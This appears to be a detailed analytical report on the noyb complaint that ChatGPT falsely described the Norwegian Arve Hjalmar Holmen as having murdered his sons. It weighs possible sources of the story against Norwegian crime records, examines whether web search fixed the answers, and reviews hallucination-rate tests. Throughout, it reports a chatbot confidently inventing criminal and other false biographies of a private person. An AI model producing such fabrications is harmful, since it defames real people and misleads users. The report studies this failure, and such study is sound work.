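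Even a properly documented repetition would not prove that the details came from the training data, because models can repeat a wrong answer that is simply their default. Staufer and Morehouse also tested eight models on 100 invented names, and many of the models repeatedly gave "ambidextrous" as the person's handedness or "+1" as the telephone number, often with high confidence. The models could not have stored these details, because the names did not belong to real people. A model could likewise have "Trondheim" as its default for a name like Arve Hjalmar Holmen and give it in every account, in which case it would be right about the real Holmen only by luck.

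### The odds of a lucky match

The likelihood of this happening by chance depends on how a model chooses the details of an invented story, but some simple assumptions give a rough estimate.

Statistics Norway counted about 215,000 people in Trondheim at the start of 2024, out of about 5.55 million in the whole country. That is 3.9%, or roughly one Norwegian in 26. If a model picked home towns in proportion to their population, it would choose Trondheim that often. Suppose it also gives the family three children in one story out of five, and decides the sex of each child by the toss of a coin. The chance of three boys is then ½ × ½ × ½, or 12.5%. To get everything right, the model has to be lucky each time:

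0.039 × 0.20 × 0.125 ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000

Each of these assumptions is probably too strict. Norwegian surnames often come from farms, and many are more common in some districts than in others, so the name may suggest a region. Trondheim is also one of the country's largest cities and appears in the news far more than a village does. The coin tosses are the least realistic assumption, because each detail in a story affects the others. Once the answer had said that a father murdered "two young boys", the surviving child was probably more likely to be a son than a daughter.

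| Assumption | Strict | Looser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model chooses Trondheim | 3.9% | 10% |
| The family has three children | 20% | 25% |
| All three are boys | 12.5% | 30% |
| All of these together | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 130 |

The looser figures are also guesses, used only to show how much the result changes with the assumptions. Moderate changes to three assumptions make the match more than seven times as likely. A similar age gap between two of the sons would lower the odds again, by an unknown amount.

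The model may also have got the town from an old web page or from the questions about the brother, which would leave only the three sons to guess. The odds of guessing them correctly by chance are 1 in 40 under the strict assumptions and about 1 in 13 under the looser ones.

### Why small odds do not exclude coincidence

The 1 in 1,000 figure is the chance that an invented story would match Holmen's family. The chance that a matching story was invented also depends on how rare the other explanations are. Anyone who concludes from the figure alone that the details were 99.9% certain not to be a coincidence is confusing the two chances, a mistake statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

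Suppose ChatGPT writes life stories about 100,000 private people, each including a town and some children. If the model has stored the right town and children for 100 of these people and uses this information half of the time, it will produce 50 correct stories. Of the other 99,900 stories, about 100 would be correct by chance at the strict odds and about 750 at the looser ones. A correct story would then more probably be a coincidence than the result of stored information, even though coincidences were rare.

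The figure of 100 people is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If the model had stored the details of 1,000 people, it would produce 500 correct stories, five times as many as luck would at the strict odds but still fewer than luck would at the looser odds. The studies of ordinary names suggest that models rarely have reliable information about a private person's family, but they do not provide a figure precise enough to show whether stored details or luck is the more likely explanation.

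The calculation also uses details chosen after the fact because they turned out to be right. Holmen could have been just as struck if ChatGPT had given his age, his employer, his wife's first name or the year he moved to Belgium. Suppose a story could include ten such details, each with a 10% chance of being right. The chance that three particular details match is 1 in 1,000, but the chance that at least three of the ten match is about 7%. People notice the matches and tend to overlook the misses, and this answer had several misses.

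Coincidences look even less likely than they are because of how such cases become known. OpenAI said in August 2024 that ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users. If a million of them had asked about themselves and 1% had received a false story about a crime, there would have been 10,000 false accusations. At the strict odds, about ten of these would include the right town and children. Those people would have much more reason to contact a privacy organisation than someone whom ChatGPT had placed in the wrong country with no children. Holmen also asked more than once, which gave ChatGPT more chances to get the details right.

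By this reasoning, a case like his was likely to turn up somewhere even if the model had no information about anyone's family, but his own case may not have been a coincidence. A single web page with his full name and the names of three boys would be better evidence than any of these calculations.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

| Test | Training data | Earlier messages | Luck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
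| Read the full chat | No mention of the details before the answer | Trondheim or three sons appear earlier | No mention of the details before the answer |
| Ask in many new chats | The details recur often | The details become rare | The details are rare, or recur as a default |
| Ask about similar invented names | The details appear much less often | Little difference in new chats | Little difference |
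| Search the training data for the name | A page links Holmen to the town or the children | No such page is necessary | No such page is necessary |

Reading the chat is the obvious first step, because it takes minutes and could settle where the details came from. noyb, Holmen and OpenAI may still have it. Datatilsynet may also be able to read it, since noyb gave the authority a permanent link. If that is a ChatGPT shared link, it should show the earlier messages as well as the answer.

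If the earlier messages contain neither the town nor the sons, the next step is to repeat the question in new chats on the same version of the model, with web search and the memory feature off. The complaint does not name the version, and Holmen may not know it, because in August 2024 ChatGPT ran on several models and switched free users from GPT-4o to the smaller GPT-4o mini when they reached their limit. OpenAI's records should show which model answered him.

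If the model produces Trondheim and three sons once in 1,000 answers, a tester needs about 3,000 new chats for a 95% chance of seeing the combination at least once. A few failed attempts to reproduce it, such as those The Decoder reported, are therefore compatible with all three explanations, even apart from the changes OpenAI had made by then. But if the combination appeared in a large share of the new chats, the earlier messages could not be necessary to produce it.

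The tester would then have to determine whether ChatGPT had stored the details or had given default answers that happened to be true. Staufer's comparison with similar names suits this. If ChatGPT placed invented people with names like Holmen's in Trondheim and gave them three sons about as often, the details would have nothing to do with him. If the details appeared far more often for his name, the training data would be the best explanation, and searching those data for his name could confirm it. noyb cannot run that search, and it told the BBC that OpenAI does not reply to requests for access to personal data.

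Staufer and colleagues recommend that anyone who tests a model in this way record the prompts, the model's name and version, and the number and times of the calls. They also recommend trying different wordings and comparing the results with those for a generic person. If noyb kept such records when it tried Holmen's name in other accounts, it could publish them without revealing anything new about his family. Outsiders could repeat the test only if OpenAI still offered the same version. Even then, the version sold to developers may behave differently from ChatGPT, which adds its own instructions to every chat.

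## Where the murder story could have come from

Knowing where ChatGPT got Trondheim and the three sons would not explain the murder, because the same details would fit a story about a house fire or a lottery win. ChatGPT could have taken the crime from another man with a similar name, a real event in Norway or something earlier in the chat. It could also have assembled the crime from patterns common to many news reports.

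Kalai and colleagues show that training would lead a model to make errors even if its training data contained none. ChatGPT could therefore have produced the murder story without anyone ever having accused a man called Holmen of anything.

### A man with a similar name

One possible explanation was that ChatGPT had confused Holmen with someone of the same or a similar name who had killed two of his sons. In TechCrunch's report *ChatGPT hit with privacy complaint over defamatory hallucinations*, a noyb spokesperson said the organisation had done research to rule out "a mix-up with another person". noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing that explained the story. The Decoder contrasts this with the case of Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter. Microsoft's Copilot said he had committed crimes he had written about, and real articles connected his name with those crimes.

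The archive search makes a namesake less likely, but it is hard to tell by how much because noyb has not published which archives it searched, in which languages, how far back or under which forms of the name. A search for the full name "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" would miss a murderer called Arve Holmen. A search for "Holmen" alone would return thousands of irrelevant articles, because the word means "the islet" and is a common place name.

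Under the Norwegian press code, journalists should be careful about naming people in crime reports, and newspapers often leave out the name of a parent who has killed a child, to protect the surviving family. A search of newspaper archives by name could therefore miss a case. But a model trained on those articles would not have learned the name from them either. It would have needed another text that named the man, perhaps an internet forum post, which a newspaper archive would not include.

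Other people have nearly the same name as Holmen. After the complaint became public, the technology site Neowin put Holmen's question to ChatGPT again. According to its article *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*, the answer mentioned people called Arve Holmen who were linked to businesses in Norway, but expressed uncertainty about whether they were the same person. Neowin mentions no crime involving any of them. Such namesakes could explain why a chatbot had once told Holmen that he was the head of a company, but they don't explain the murder story.

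### Norwegian records for December 2020

ChatGPT's story has a place and a month, so it can be compared with Norwegian records. Redningsselskapet, the Norwegian Society for Sea Rescue, publishes a monthly count of drownings. Its *Drukningsstatistikk* (2020) lists six deaths in five counties for December 2020, none of them in Trøndelag, the county that includes Trondheim. All six victims were men, and the youngest whose age is known was 19. For all of 2020, it lists 88 deaths, four of them children under 15, plus seven people of unknown age.

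These figures cover only accidents, so they cannot rule out a murder. Retriever, a media monitoring company, compiles them from Norwegian news coverage. The December edition removed an earlier drowning in a mine in Arendal because two people now faced homicide charges over it. If someone had murdered two boys and left them in a pond, the count should have excluded them for the same reason. The figures are better evidence against another explanation, that two boys drowned by accident in Trondheim that month and ChatGPT turned the accident into a crime.

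The better source for murders is the register of intentional killings kept by Kripos, Norway's national criminal investigation service, which includes cases that have not yet led to a conviction. Kripos' *Nasjonal drapsoversikt 2020* (2021) counts 28 cases with 31 victims in 2020. Two of the cases were in Trøndelag, but the three cases with two victims each were in other police districts (Øst, Vest and Sør-Vest).

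Kripos recorded no killings in 2020 in its combined category for drowning, poison and fire. This is not conclusive, because ChatGPT's answer, as noyb quoted it, places the boys in a pond without claiming that they drowned. The ages are stronger evidence. Kripos' *Nasjonal drapsoversikt 2021* (2022) revised the 2020 count to 26 cases and 29 victims, with three cases in Trøndelag. None of the 29 victims was aged 10 to 17, but the older boy in ChatGPT's story was 10.

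ChatGPT might have described a real crime and got the year or the ages wrong. The June 2021 figures allow a check across 2011 to 2020, because they give the number of male victims killed by a parent each year. There were two in 2014, two in 2020 and at most one in every other year. Every case in 2014 had a single victim, and the double killings of 2020 happened outside Trøndelag. On those figures, no parent in the Trondheim area killed two sons in one case during the decade. The later revision adds only one victim killed by a parent to the 2020 total, too few for another pair of brothers.

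A conviction for a double murder in Trondheim in December 2020, or in the preceding decade, is therefore almost certainly an invention. The records don't rule out an older crime or one in another country. They also contain no names, so they cannot show whether a man called Holmen committed a different murder elsewhere in Norway. The only evidence on that point is noyb's archive search.

### Real tragedies that resemble the story

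The same police figures include a case that resembles the main part of the story. Two of the victims in 2020 were siblings under ten, and a parent killed two male victims that year. These were almost certainly the same two children, which would mean that a parent in Norway killed two young brothers in the year ChatGPT gave. But the killing took place in another part of the country, the boys were not drowned, and neither was as old as 10.

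A drowning in Tromsø, in northern Norway, matches other details. *Investigation following the tragic drowning in Tromsø*, by Ukom, the Norwegian board that investigates serious events in health care, reports that a mother and her three daughters were in the sea when rescuers reached them in December 2019. The mother and the two older girls died, and the youngest survived.

The Tromsø deaths and ChatGPT's story both involve a Norwegian city in December, water, and three children of the same sex, one of whom survived. The two girls who died were three years apart in age, like the two boys in ChatGPT's answer. But ChatGPT's story has a father instead of a mother and a pond instead of the sea. It also includes a trial, which could not have happened in Tromsø because the mother died too. noyb, TechCrunch, the BBC and The Decoder have not linked the Tromsø deaths to the answer about Holmen.

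A third partial match comes from 2021, the year after the one ChatGPT named. According to Kripos, that year's homicide victims included siblings aged 10 and 12, who were shot dead. Norway has about 25 homicide cases a year, yet in each of three consecutive years at least one tragedy there shared several details with the story. A search that also covered Sweden, Britain and the United States would find many more.

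As with the true details about Holmen's family, anyone looking for matches can decide afterwards which ones count. They can count the month in the Tromsø case and the children's sex in the 2020 case, because those are the details that fit. Among enough tragedies, some will resemble the story whether or not the model read about them. A shared detail that was arbitrary and rare, such as an unusual phrase from a newspaper report, would be much better evidence that the model drew on a particular case.

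The model may still have used one of these events, or parts of several. Training does not store news stories separately, so a model can combine a place from one report with a family from another. But the resemblance is no reason to think the source was the Tromsø event rather than another.

### Patterns in crime reporting

If the story is not based on a single event, the model may have drawn on patterns common in news reports about private people. Most people who appear in a newspaper are mentioned only briefly, in a race result or a birthday notice. When a national newspaper writes at length about a private person, the reason is often a crime or an accident. A model writing at length about an unfamiliar Norwegian may therefore tend to include a crime or an accident, and then keep the rest of the text consistent with it.

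In the TechCrunch report, Lomas speculated that the training data contained many stories of filicide, the killing of one's own child, and that these influenced the choice of words. Neowin made much the same guess and also called it speculation. In its statement, noyb offered only the general explanation that systems which predict the next word "just make up stories".

The crime in ChatGPT's answer is unlike most murders in Norway. Kripos counted 288 homicide cases from 2011 to 2020, and the killer used a knife or another stabbing weapon in 141 of them. Drowning, poison and fire together accounted for 13 cases. Only 13 of the 375 victims were children of the perpetrator, or about 4% excluding the 77 people killed in the terror attacks of 22 July 2011. A model that generated crimes in proportion to how often they occur would rarely produce this one.

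A model learns from texts about crimes, and newspapers write far more about a father who kills his children than about a stabbing between two acquaintances. ChatGPT's use of English may have strengthened this effect, because the English-language press ignores most Norwegian murders unless they are exceptionally shocking. English texts could therefore link "Norwegian" and "Trondheim" to a family tragedy more strongly than Norwegian texts do. This explanation is plausible, but nobody outside OpenAI can count the relevant articles in the training data.

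Once the story had two murdered boys, their father was an unsurprising culprit. Kripos' *Nasjonal drapsoversikt 2017* reviewed 24 cases of child homicide and found that biological parents had killed 54% of the children. Six of the 22 perpetrators, all of them parents, killed themselves afterwards. In ChatGPT's version the father lives and is tried and sentenced, which is one of the common endings. It may also get the most coverage, because reporters can write about a trial for months.

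Fabricated text may also tend to take the form of a story. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), which discusses research on persuasion and deception by language models, cites a finding by Sui and colleagues that hallucinations are more narrative and more coherent than true output. A murder with victims, a culprit and a sentence makes a fuller story than a quiet career in a museum, but so does a daring rescue or an Olympic medal. The finding gives no reason to expect a murder over either of these.

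*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* also argues that hallucinations are randomly distributed and therefore less likely to mislead society systematically. The news-pattern explanation implies an exception if models tend to give private people a criminal past, because the errors would mostly do the same kind of harm even though each story is different.

### How often invented lives include a crime

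The news-pattern explanation depends on how often models include a crime when they invent a life story for someone they have no information about. The research on fabrication described so far mainly measures how often models invent things and reveals little about which events they invent. *PhantomBench*, for example, refers to a well-established finding that models fabricate more about a subject the less often it appears in their training data. This makes false statements about a private person likely, but they could just as easily be about a football career as a murder.

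In earlier answers, ChatGPT called Holmen a politician or a company head, which suggests that it could invent stories about him that did not involve a crime. Those answers are too few to estimate how often its invented biographies include one. Press reports can't provide an estimate either, because people whom ChatGPT calls murderers have far more reason to complain than people it calls novelists. Most published cases would therefore involve a crime even if few invented biographies did.

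Earlier messages in Holmen's chat could have made ChatGPT more likely to invent a crime, even without any general tendency of this kind. If one of its false stories about his brother involved a death or a court case, that story was in the model's context when it began writing about a second man named Holmen. noyb has not published what those stories were about. Matching answers from new chats in other accounts would count against this explanation.

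A researcher could test the news-pattern explanation without access to OpenAI's training data. They would ask ChatGPT "Who is ...?" about several hundred invented Norwegian names, each in a new chat with web search switched off. They would count how many of the life stories include a crime, an accident or neither, leaving out answers in which the model declines to answer. A second round with "What does ... do for a living?" would show how much the results depend on the wording. Swedish or American names would show whether nationality makes a difference.

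If ChatGPT wrote 300 biographies for invented names and none included a crime, the true rate would probably be below 1%. That would be evidence against a strong tendency to turn unknown Norwegians into criminals, although a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would still produce such stories occasionally. At a rate of 10%, the answer about Holmen would be an ordinary error. Invented names are not a perfect substitute for real private people, but according to *PhantomBench*, models treat nonexistent and rare concepts in much the same way.

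Such a test could show that a murder story is a likely kind of invention, but not that this particular story had no source. Showing that would require searching the training data of the model that answered Holmen for his name and for reports of similar crimes. Some methods can estimate how much a single training document contributed to an answer, but they require both the data and the model's parameters, and OpenAI has released neither. For now, noyb's search makes a namesake unlikely, and the police figures almost rule out a real double murder of this kind in Trondheim. No one has tested whether the earlier chat or crime reporting influenced the story.

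## How ChatGPT's answers about Holmen changed after web search was added

By 20 March 2025, when noyb made the complaint public, ChatGPT had apparently stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI and noyb both linked this to web search, which adds text from web pages to the model's context before it answers. That explanation is uncertain because ChatGPT could already access the web before August 2024, OpenAI changed the model several times over the following months, and journalists who repeated Holmen's question got very different answers.

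### When ChatGPT gained access to the web

According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, ChatGPT first got web access on 23 March 2023, when the company began giving an experimental browsing plugin to people on a waiting list. From 12 May, OpenAI offered browsing as a beta feature to subscribers of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version. It switched browsing off on 3 July because it sometimes displayed content in ways OpenAI didn't want, such as reproducing a page's full text on request. Browsing returned for Plus users on 27 September and left beta on 17 October, but users still had to select "Browse with Bing" from a menu.

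Free users did not get web access until 2024. In May, OpenAI promised them answers from "both the model and the web" over the coming weeks in *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*. The Decoder reported the change soon afterwards in *OpenAI upgrades free ChatGPT with internet access and more*. On 25 July, OpenAI began testing a separate search product with a small group of users and publishers. *SearchGPT Prototype* (2024) describes it as a temporary product whose best features would later be added to ChatGPT.

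The result, ChatGPT search, opened on 31 October 2024 to paying Plus and Team users and people on the prototype's waiting list. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) records that the company extended it to all logged-in users on 16 December and to everyone, with or without an account, on 5 February 2025. ChatGPT searches automatically depending on the question, and users can also start a search by clicking an icon. OpenAI presented the feature as an improvement on existing web access, writing that ChatGPT could now search the web "in a much better way than before".

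### What was available in August 2024

ChatGPT search did not exist when Holmen asked his question, but the older browsing feature did. Plus subscribers had been able to use it for most of a year. Free users could get answers from the web while using GPT-4o, but once they reached a message limit, ChatGPT switched them to a smaller model, and OpenAI had promised web answers only with GPT-4o. Neither noyb nor OpenAI has published Holmen's account type or which model answered him, so it is unclear whether he had web access that day.

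ChatGPT probably did not search the web for this answer. OpenAI had advertised browsing in 2023 as giving information "complete with direct links to sources", and the text that noyb and the BBC transcribed contains no links. ChatGPT could have searched, found nothing and invented the story anyway, but it more likely answered from its parameters and the chat alone, which it could do even in an account with web access.

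If Holmen's account did have browsing, ChatGPT didn't use it to answer his question. The software still determines whether to search the web unless the user clicks the search icon. According to noyb, ChatGPT now searches the internet when someone asks it who a person is. That should make false answers like the one Holmen received less likely, but neither noyb nor OpenAI has said how often ChatGPT skips the search.

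### How OpenAI and noyb explained the change

OpenAI gave the BBC and Euronews the same statement, which Davies (2025) quoted for Euronews in *OpenAI faces European privacy complaint*. OpenAI said that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that the online search added since then "improves accuracy". This claim was about accuracy in general, and OpenAI did not claim that it had corrected the answer about Holmen or that a search would have prevented it.

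noyb described the change in two ways on the same day. In its press statement, noyb wrote that ChatGPT "has stopped telling lies about him being a murderer" and presented this as a result of web search. In the complaint to Datatilsynet, noyb was more careful. It wrote that the new model with web search "might mean that it is less likely" for the output to recur. It added that the original conversation still existed, so the change affected only new answers.

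Davies repeated that ChatGPT no longer says Holmen murdered his sons. Heise online reported the same and attributed the explanation for the change to noyb. A more cautious claim would fit the evidence better, because noyb did not publish how many times it had repeated the question.

noyb's admission still carries some weight. Its complaint would have been stronger if ChatGPT were still accusing Holmen, so it had no obvious reason to report an improvement that had not happened. But noyb cannot see inside ChatGPT any more than other outsiders can. It knew that the accusation had stopped appearing and that OpenAI had added search, and it inferred that one had caused the other.

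### The answers journalists got in March 2025

Lomas asked ChatGPT the question twice for her TechCrunch report. The first time, ChatGPT showed photos of different people and said it had found no information about anyone with that name. The second time, it called Holmen a musician with an album titled "Honky Tonk Inferno".

The first answer is close to what ChatGPT should have told Holmen in August 2024, although a reader could have mistaken one of the strangers in the photos for him. The second is almost certainly wrong, because noyb had told the regulator that Holmen had never been in the public eye. ChatGPT may have invented the musician or found a real one with a similar name. This mistake is far less harmful than the murder story, but in both cases ChatGPT confidently described a public life that Holmen does not appear to have had.

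Other people got different answers. Neowin got one about the businesspeople called Arve Holmen. A news report reposted by the site TechYes found that the same question now returned only results about noyb's complaint. The Decoder tried ChatGPT, Mistral, Gemini, Deepseek and Claude and could not reproduce the murder claim in any of them, but didn't publish the answers or the number of attempts.

The Decoder did not get the murder story from the other four chatbots, but this does not help show whether search fixed ChatGPT, because nobody had reported those chatbots producing the story before.

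The publicity also made these tests less useful. From 20 March 2025, a search for Holmen's full name could find news reports explaining that ChatGPT had falsely accused him. These reports help to protect him, but almost no other private person has that protection. A correct answer based on those reports doesn't show what a model would do when a search for a name returns nothing useful, which was probably Holmen's situation in August 2024.

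The first answer Lomas received may be the best indication of that. TechCrunch was among the first outlets to publish the story, and before the coverage appeared, ChatGPT would be expected to find no information about Holmen. Yet on her second attempt, it described him as a musician. If ChatGPT searched both times, it gave a false biography the second time instead of admitting again that it had found no information.

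The answers about the complaint at least show search working as OpenAI intended. After an update in January 2025, GPT-4o's training data ended in June 2024, according to OpenAI's *Model release notes*. The model could not have learned about a complaint from March 2025 in training, so that information must have come from the web.

### How many chats a test needs

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the absence of a claim from a few answers does not show that the model has stopped producing it. If a claim appears in a share *p* of new chats, and the chats are independent of each other, the chance that it is missing from all of *n* chats is

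(1 − p)ⁿ

If ChatGPT still called Holmen a murderer in 5% of new chats, the chance of ten chats in a row without the claim would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A journalist who asked ten times would therefore probably report that the problem had gone.

If ChatGPT still made the accusation in 5% of chats, the chance of seeing none would be 5.1% after 58 chats and 4.8% after 59. A tester therefore needs at least 59 chats without an accusation to rule out a 5% rate with the usual 95% confidence. A single accusation would show that ChatGPT could still produce the claim.

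| Clean chats in a row | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | Rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | Above 95% |
| 2 | 90% | Above 78% |
| 5 | 77% | Above 45% |
| 10 | 60% | Above 26% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 5% and above |
| 299 | Practically zero | 1% and above |

The March 2025 reports describe at least five ChatGPT answers without the accusation: two from TechCrunch and at least one each from The Decoder, Neowin and the report on TechYes. If they all came from the same version under the same conditions, five such answers rule out only accusation rates above about 45%. They are good evidence that ChatGPT no longer accused Holmen most of the time, but it could still have done so in one chat out of ten.

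The calculation favors the tests by assuming that every tester opened a new chat and that all five answers are equally informative. The later answers probably drew on news coverage of the complaint, so they reveal little about what ChatGPT would have written without that coverage. Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. An answer that falsely called Holmen a convicted fraudster, for example, would pass a test that checked only for the murder story, but it would still harm him.

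Showing that the answers changed also requires knowing how often ChatGPT told the murder story in August 2024. If it did so in half of all new chats, five clean answers would have had only about a 3% chance without a change, so they would point to a real one. If it did so in one chat out of a hundred, there was a 95% chance of getting five clean answers even if OpenAI had changed nothing. noyb claims to have reproduced the story in other accounts, so it may have the figures needed to tell these cases apart.

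### Why the cause is unclear

OpenAI also changed the models behind ChatGPT between August 2024 and March 2025, so even a large drop in the rate would not show that search caused it. The dates in this table come from OpenAI's pages.

| Date | Change to search | Change to the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 August 2024 | | Update to GPT-4o |
| 3 September 2024 | | Update to GPT-4o |
| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT search for Plus, Team and the waiting list | A specially trained GPT-4o handles searches |
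| 5 November 2024 | | Update to GPT-4o mini |
| 20 November 2024 | | Update to GPT-4o for paying users |
| 16 December 2024 | Search for all logged-in users | |
| 29 January 2025 | | GPT-4o's training data extended from November 2023 to June 2024 |
| 5 February 2025 | Search for everyone | |

Any of these updates could have affected the answer about Holmen. OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the August update, but that the company was still working out how to measure and explain such differences in detail. noyb blacked out the day of Holmen's question, so outsiders cannot tell whether he asked it before or after that update.

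A small change in the model could have been enough to make the murder story rare. If the story depended on seven choices and an update made each one a fifth less likely, the whole story would be about 21% as likely as before (0.8⁷). The model would still invent a life for Holmen about as often, but usually a different one.

Another reason the effects of search and of changes to the model are hard to separate is that OpenAI further trained the version of GPT-4o that handles searches. The training used synthetic data, including outputs from OpenAI's o1-preview model. It may have made GPT-4o more willing to report that it had found nothing, which would be an improvement in the model as much as in the search. The January update also involved both, since OpenAI expected the newer training data to help GPT-4o frame its web searches.

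The conversations also differed, because Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in the same chat, while a journalist who tried Holmen's name in March 2025 presumably did so without those messages. If the earlier messages pushed the model towards a crime story, a new chat might not have produced one even in August 2024.

OpenAI may also have acted more directly. According to Davies, it told Euronews that it has safety systems to reduce inaccurate, harmful or defamatory outputs and that it keeps improving how its models respond to questions about real people. In an earlier case, noyb reports, OpenAI said it could block data on certain prompts. It had not blocked Holmen's name altogether, because ChatGPT still answered questions about him in March 2025. Outsiders could not detect a narrower filter that stopped only the accusation. There is no evidence that OpenAI installed one, but it knew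 of the problem because Holmen had written to the company about the answer.

If OpenAI has kept the August 2024 version of the model, it could separate the effect of search from the effect of the model change. It would ask the old and new models the question with search on and with search off, using a new chat each time. Running 59 chats for each of the four combinations would take 236 chats. If the old model often produced the murder story without search but never with it, search would be enough to prevent it. If the new model never produced the story even without search, the model change would have been enough. The searches would have to be limited to web pages from before the complaint, because they would otherwise find news about it.

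The March 2025 tests cover at most one combination of model and search setting, the new model with search available. Holmen's question produced a single answer from the old model, probably without search. Both the model and the availability of search differ, so comparing the answers can't show which change mattered.

### What improved and what did not

The best-supported improvement is that the accusation stopped appearing in the answers people reported. noyb acknowledged this against its own interest, and none of the journalists who repeated the question reported seeing the murder story. Many readers presumably also typed in the name once the case was in the news, and a new accusation would have been newsworthy. This suggests that the claim had become uncommon, though too few tests were published to show that it had disappeared.

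There is much less evidence that ChatGPT's answer about Holmen had become accurate. An accurate answer would have been that ChatGPT had no reliable information about him or, after 20 March, that he was the man in the complaint. People did get both answers, but ChatGPT wrongly identified him as the musician in one of Lomas's two attempts. That is a poor result, though two attempts are far too few to estimate an error rate. OpenAI's statement that search "improves accuracy" could be true overall while answers about Holmen remained unreliable. When OpenAI upgraded search again in 2025, it warned that ChatGPT "may still make occasional mistakes" and asked users to check its responses.

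The evidence does not show that OpenAI had removed the model's tendency to invent facts, and the musician is a reason to doubt that it had, unless he was a real person with the same name. Search gives the model more text to work from but doesn't change how it writes. If the search finds a good page about the right person, the model's likely continuation of that text will often be true. If it finds nothing, or pages about several people with similar names, the model must still decline to answer rather than invent something.

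Adding search also does not change the model's parameters. OpenAI wrote that its search prototype was separate from the training of its models, so whatever made the model likely to produce the murder story could have remained in it. This possibility became part of noyb's argument for deletion. When a question does not trigger a search, ChatGPT still answers from its parameters and the chat alone, as it probably did for Holmen.

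## How chatbots with web search still make false claims about people

How much web search helps with a question about a museum worker depends on whether the chatbot searches at all, what it finds under his name and what it writes if it finds nothing. Some errors in search-based answers are harder to spot than pure inventions because they come with a link to a real page.

### From the question to the answer

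Chatbots with search work in similar ways. The software first determines whether a question calls for a search. If it does, the model writes a query, and a search engine returns a list of matching pages. The software adds text from some of these pages to the model's context. The model then writes its answer using that text, the rest of the chat and its own parameters.

The simplest failure is that the chatbot does not search. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the company's tests of its GPT-5 models, ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many requests that reach the models through other companies' software do not use it. A recruiter who looks up an applicant in such a program could get an answer from the model's parameters alone, as Holmen probably did, and not know it.

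The wording of the search query matters more for an ordinary name than for a famous one. If the model shortens "Arve Hjalmar Holmen" to "Arve Holmen", the results will cover several men, which may be how Neowin got its answer about businesspeople of that name. Words that the model adds also affect the results. If a user asks whether a man has a criminal record, the query will probably include a word such as "convicted", and the search engine will favor court reports over a list of museum staff.

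A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query, but it can't determine which person the user means. Suppose ten people share a name, and newspapers have covered only one of them, who was tried and convicted of a crime. A search for the name then returns that person every time. If users ask about each of the ten equally often, a chatbot that attributes the results to the person the user asked about will be wrong nine times out of ten, each time accusing an innocent person of a crime. If there were many pages about one of the other nine, those pages would at least compete with the ones about the convicted person for a place in the results.

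The text that reaches the model may also be incomplete. An extract from a long article can lack the author's name, the date or the paragraph about an acquittal on appeal. Extracts about two people with the same name can appear together in the context, with nothing to show that they concern different people.

The model writes its answer by combining the pages with what it learned in training. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a ChatGPT update, describes the newer model as better at balancing what it finds online "with its own knowledge and reasoning". This helps when the pages are poor, but it also means that a sentence in the answer may not come from any page. OpenAI illustrates the improvement with a question about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason. The older GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's contract with the New York Mets, which dated from the previous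 offseason. OpenAI does not show whether the older model had searched, but it presents the example under the heading of better answers from the web.

### Error rates with and without search

When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave several models the same questions with browsing on and off. One set of questions, FActScore, asks for biographies of notable people. Another, LongFact, contains questions that a language model wrote, some about broad concepts and others about specific people, places or things.

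OpenAI used its model o3 to grade the answers. o3 listed every factual claim in an answer, then checked the claims on the web in groups of ten and marked each as true, false or unsure. The results are error rates per claim, so an answer with twenty claims and one mistake has an error rate of 5%. The figures below come from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*.

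| Model | Biographies, search off | Biographies, search on | Concepts, search off | Concepts, search on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 3.7% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 7.8% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| o3 | 24.2% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 37.7% | 5.1% | 2.3% | 3.1% |

Search reduced errors in biographies by 73% to 86%, depending on the model. It helped much less with questions about concepts, and o4-mini made slightly more errors on these with search, though the difference may be due to chance. The gap between biographies and concepts makes sense because biographies are full of dates, places and job titles, which a model can easily get wrong from memory but can find on a single good page.

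The choice of model mattered about as much as search did. On biographies, gpt-5-thinking made fewer errors without search than o3 did with it. GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT when Holmen asked his question, had a 5.6% error rate without search, almost the same as o3 with search. OpenAI published no figure for GPT-4o with search on this test. These results are another reason to be cautious about crediting search alone for the disappearance of the murder story.

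The people in FActScore are notable, so a search can usually find good pages about them. Their biographies are also comparatively easy for a model without search. GPT-4o got 5.6% of its claims about them wrong, but without web access it answered 52% of SimpleQA's short factual questions incorrectly. Neither figure measures how much search would help with a man who has hardly any web pages about him.

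The grading method would not work well for such a man either. If the tested model and the grader both found a page about his namesake, the grader could mark a false accusation as true. If there were no pages, the grader could only mark the claims as unsure. A test with private people needs judges who already know the facts, such as the participants who checked GPT-4o's guesses about themselves in Staufer and Morehouse's study. Another weakness is that o3 graded its own answers as well as the other models'.

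### How many errors remain with search on

OpenAI also tested its models on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations, only with browsing enabled. *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* shows that 20.6% of GPT-4o's responses contained at least one major false claim, compared with 4.8% for gpt-5-thinking. A different grading model found the errors, and human checkers agreed with 75% of its judgments. OpenAI examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people.

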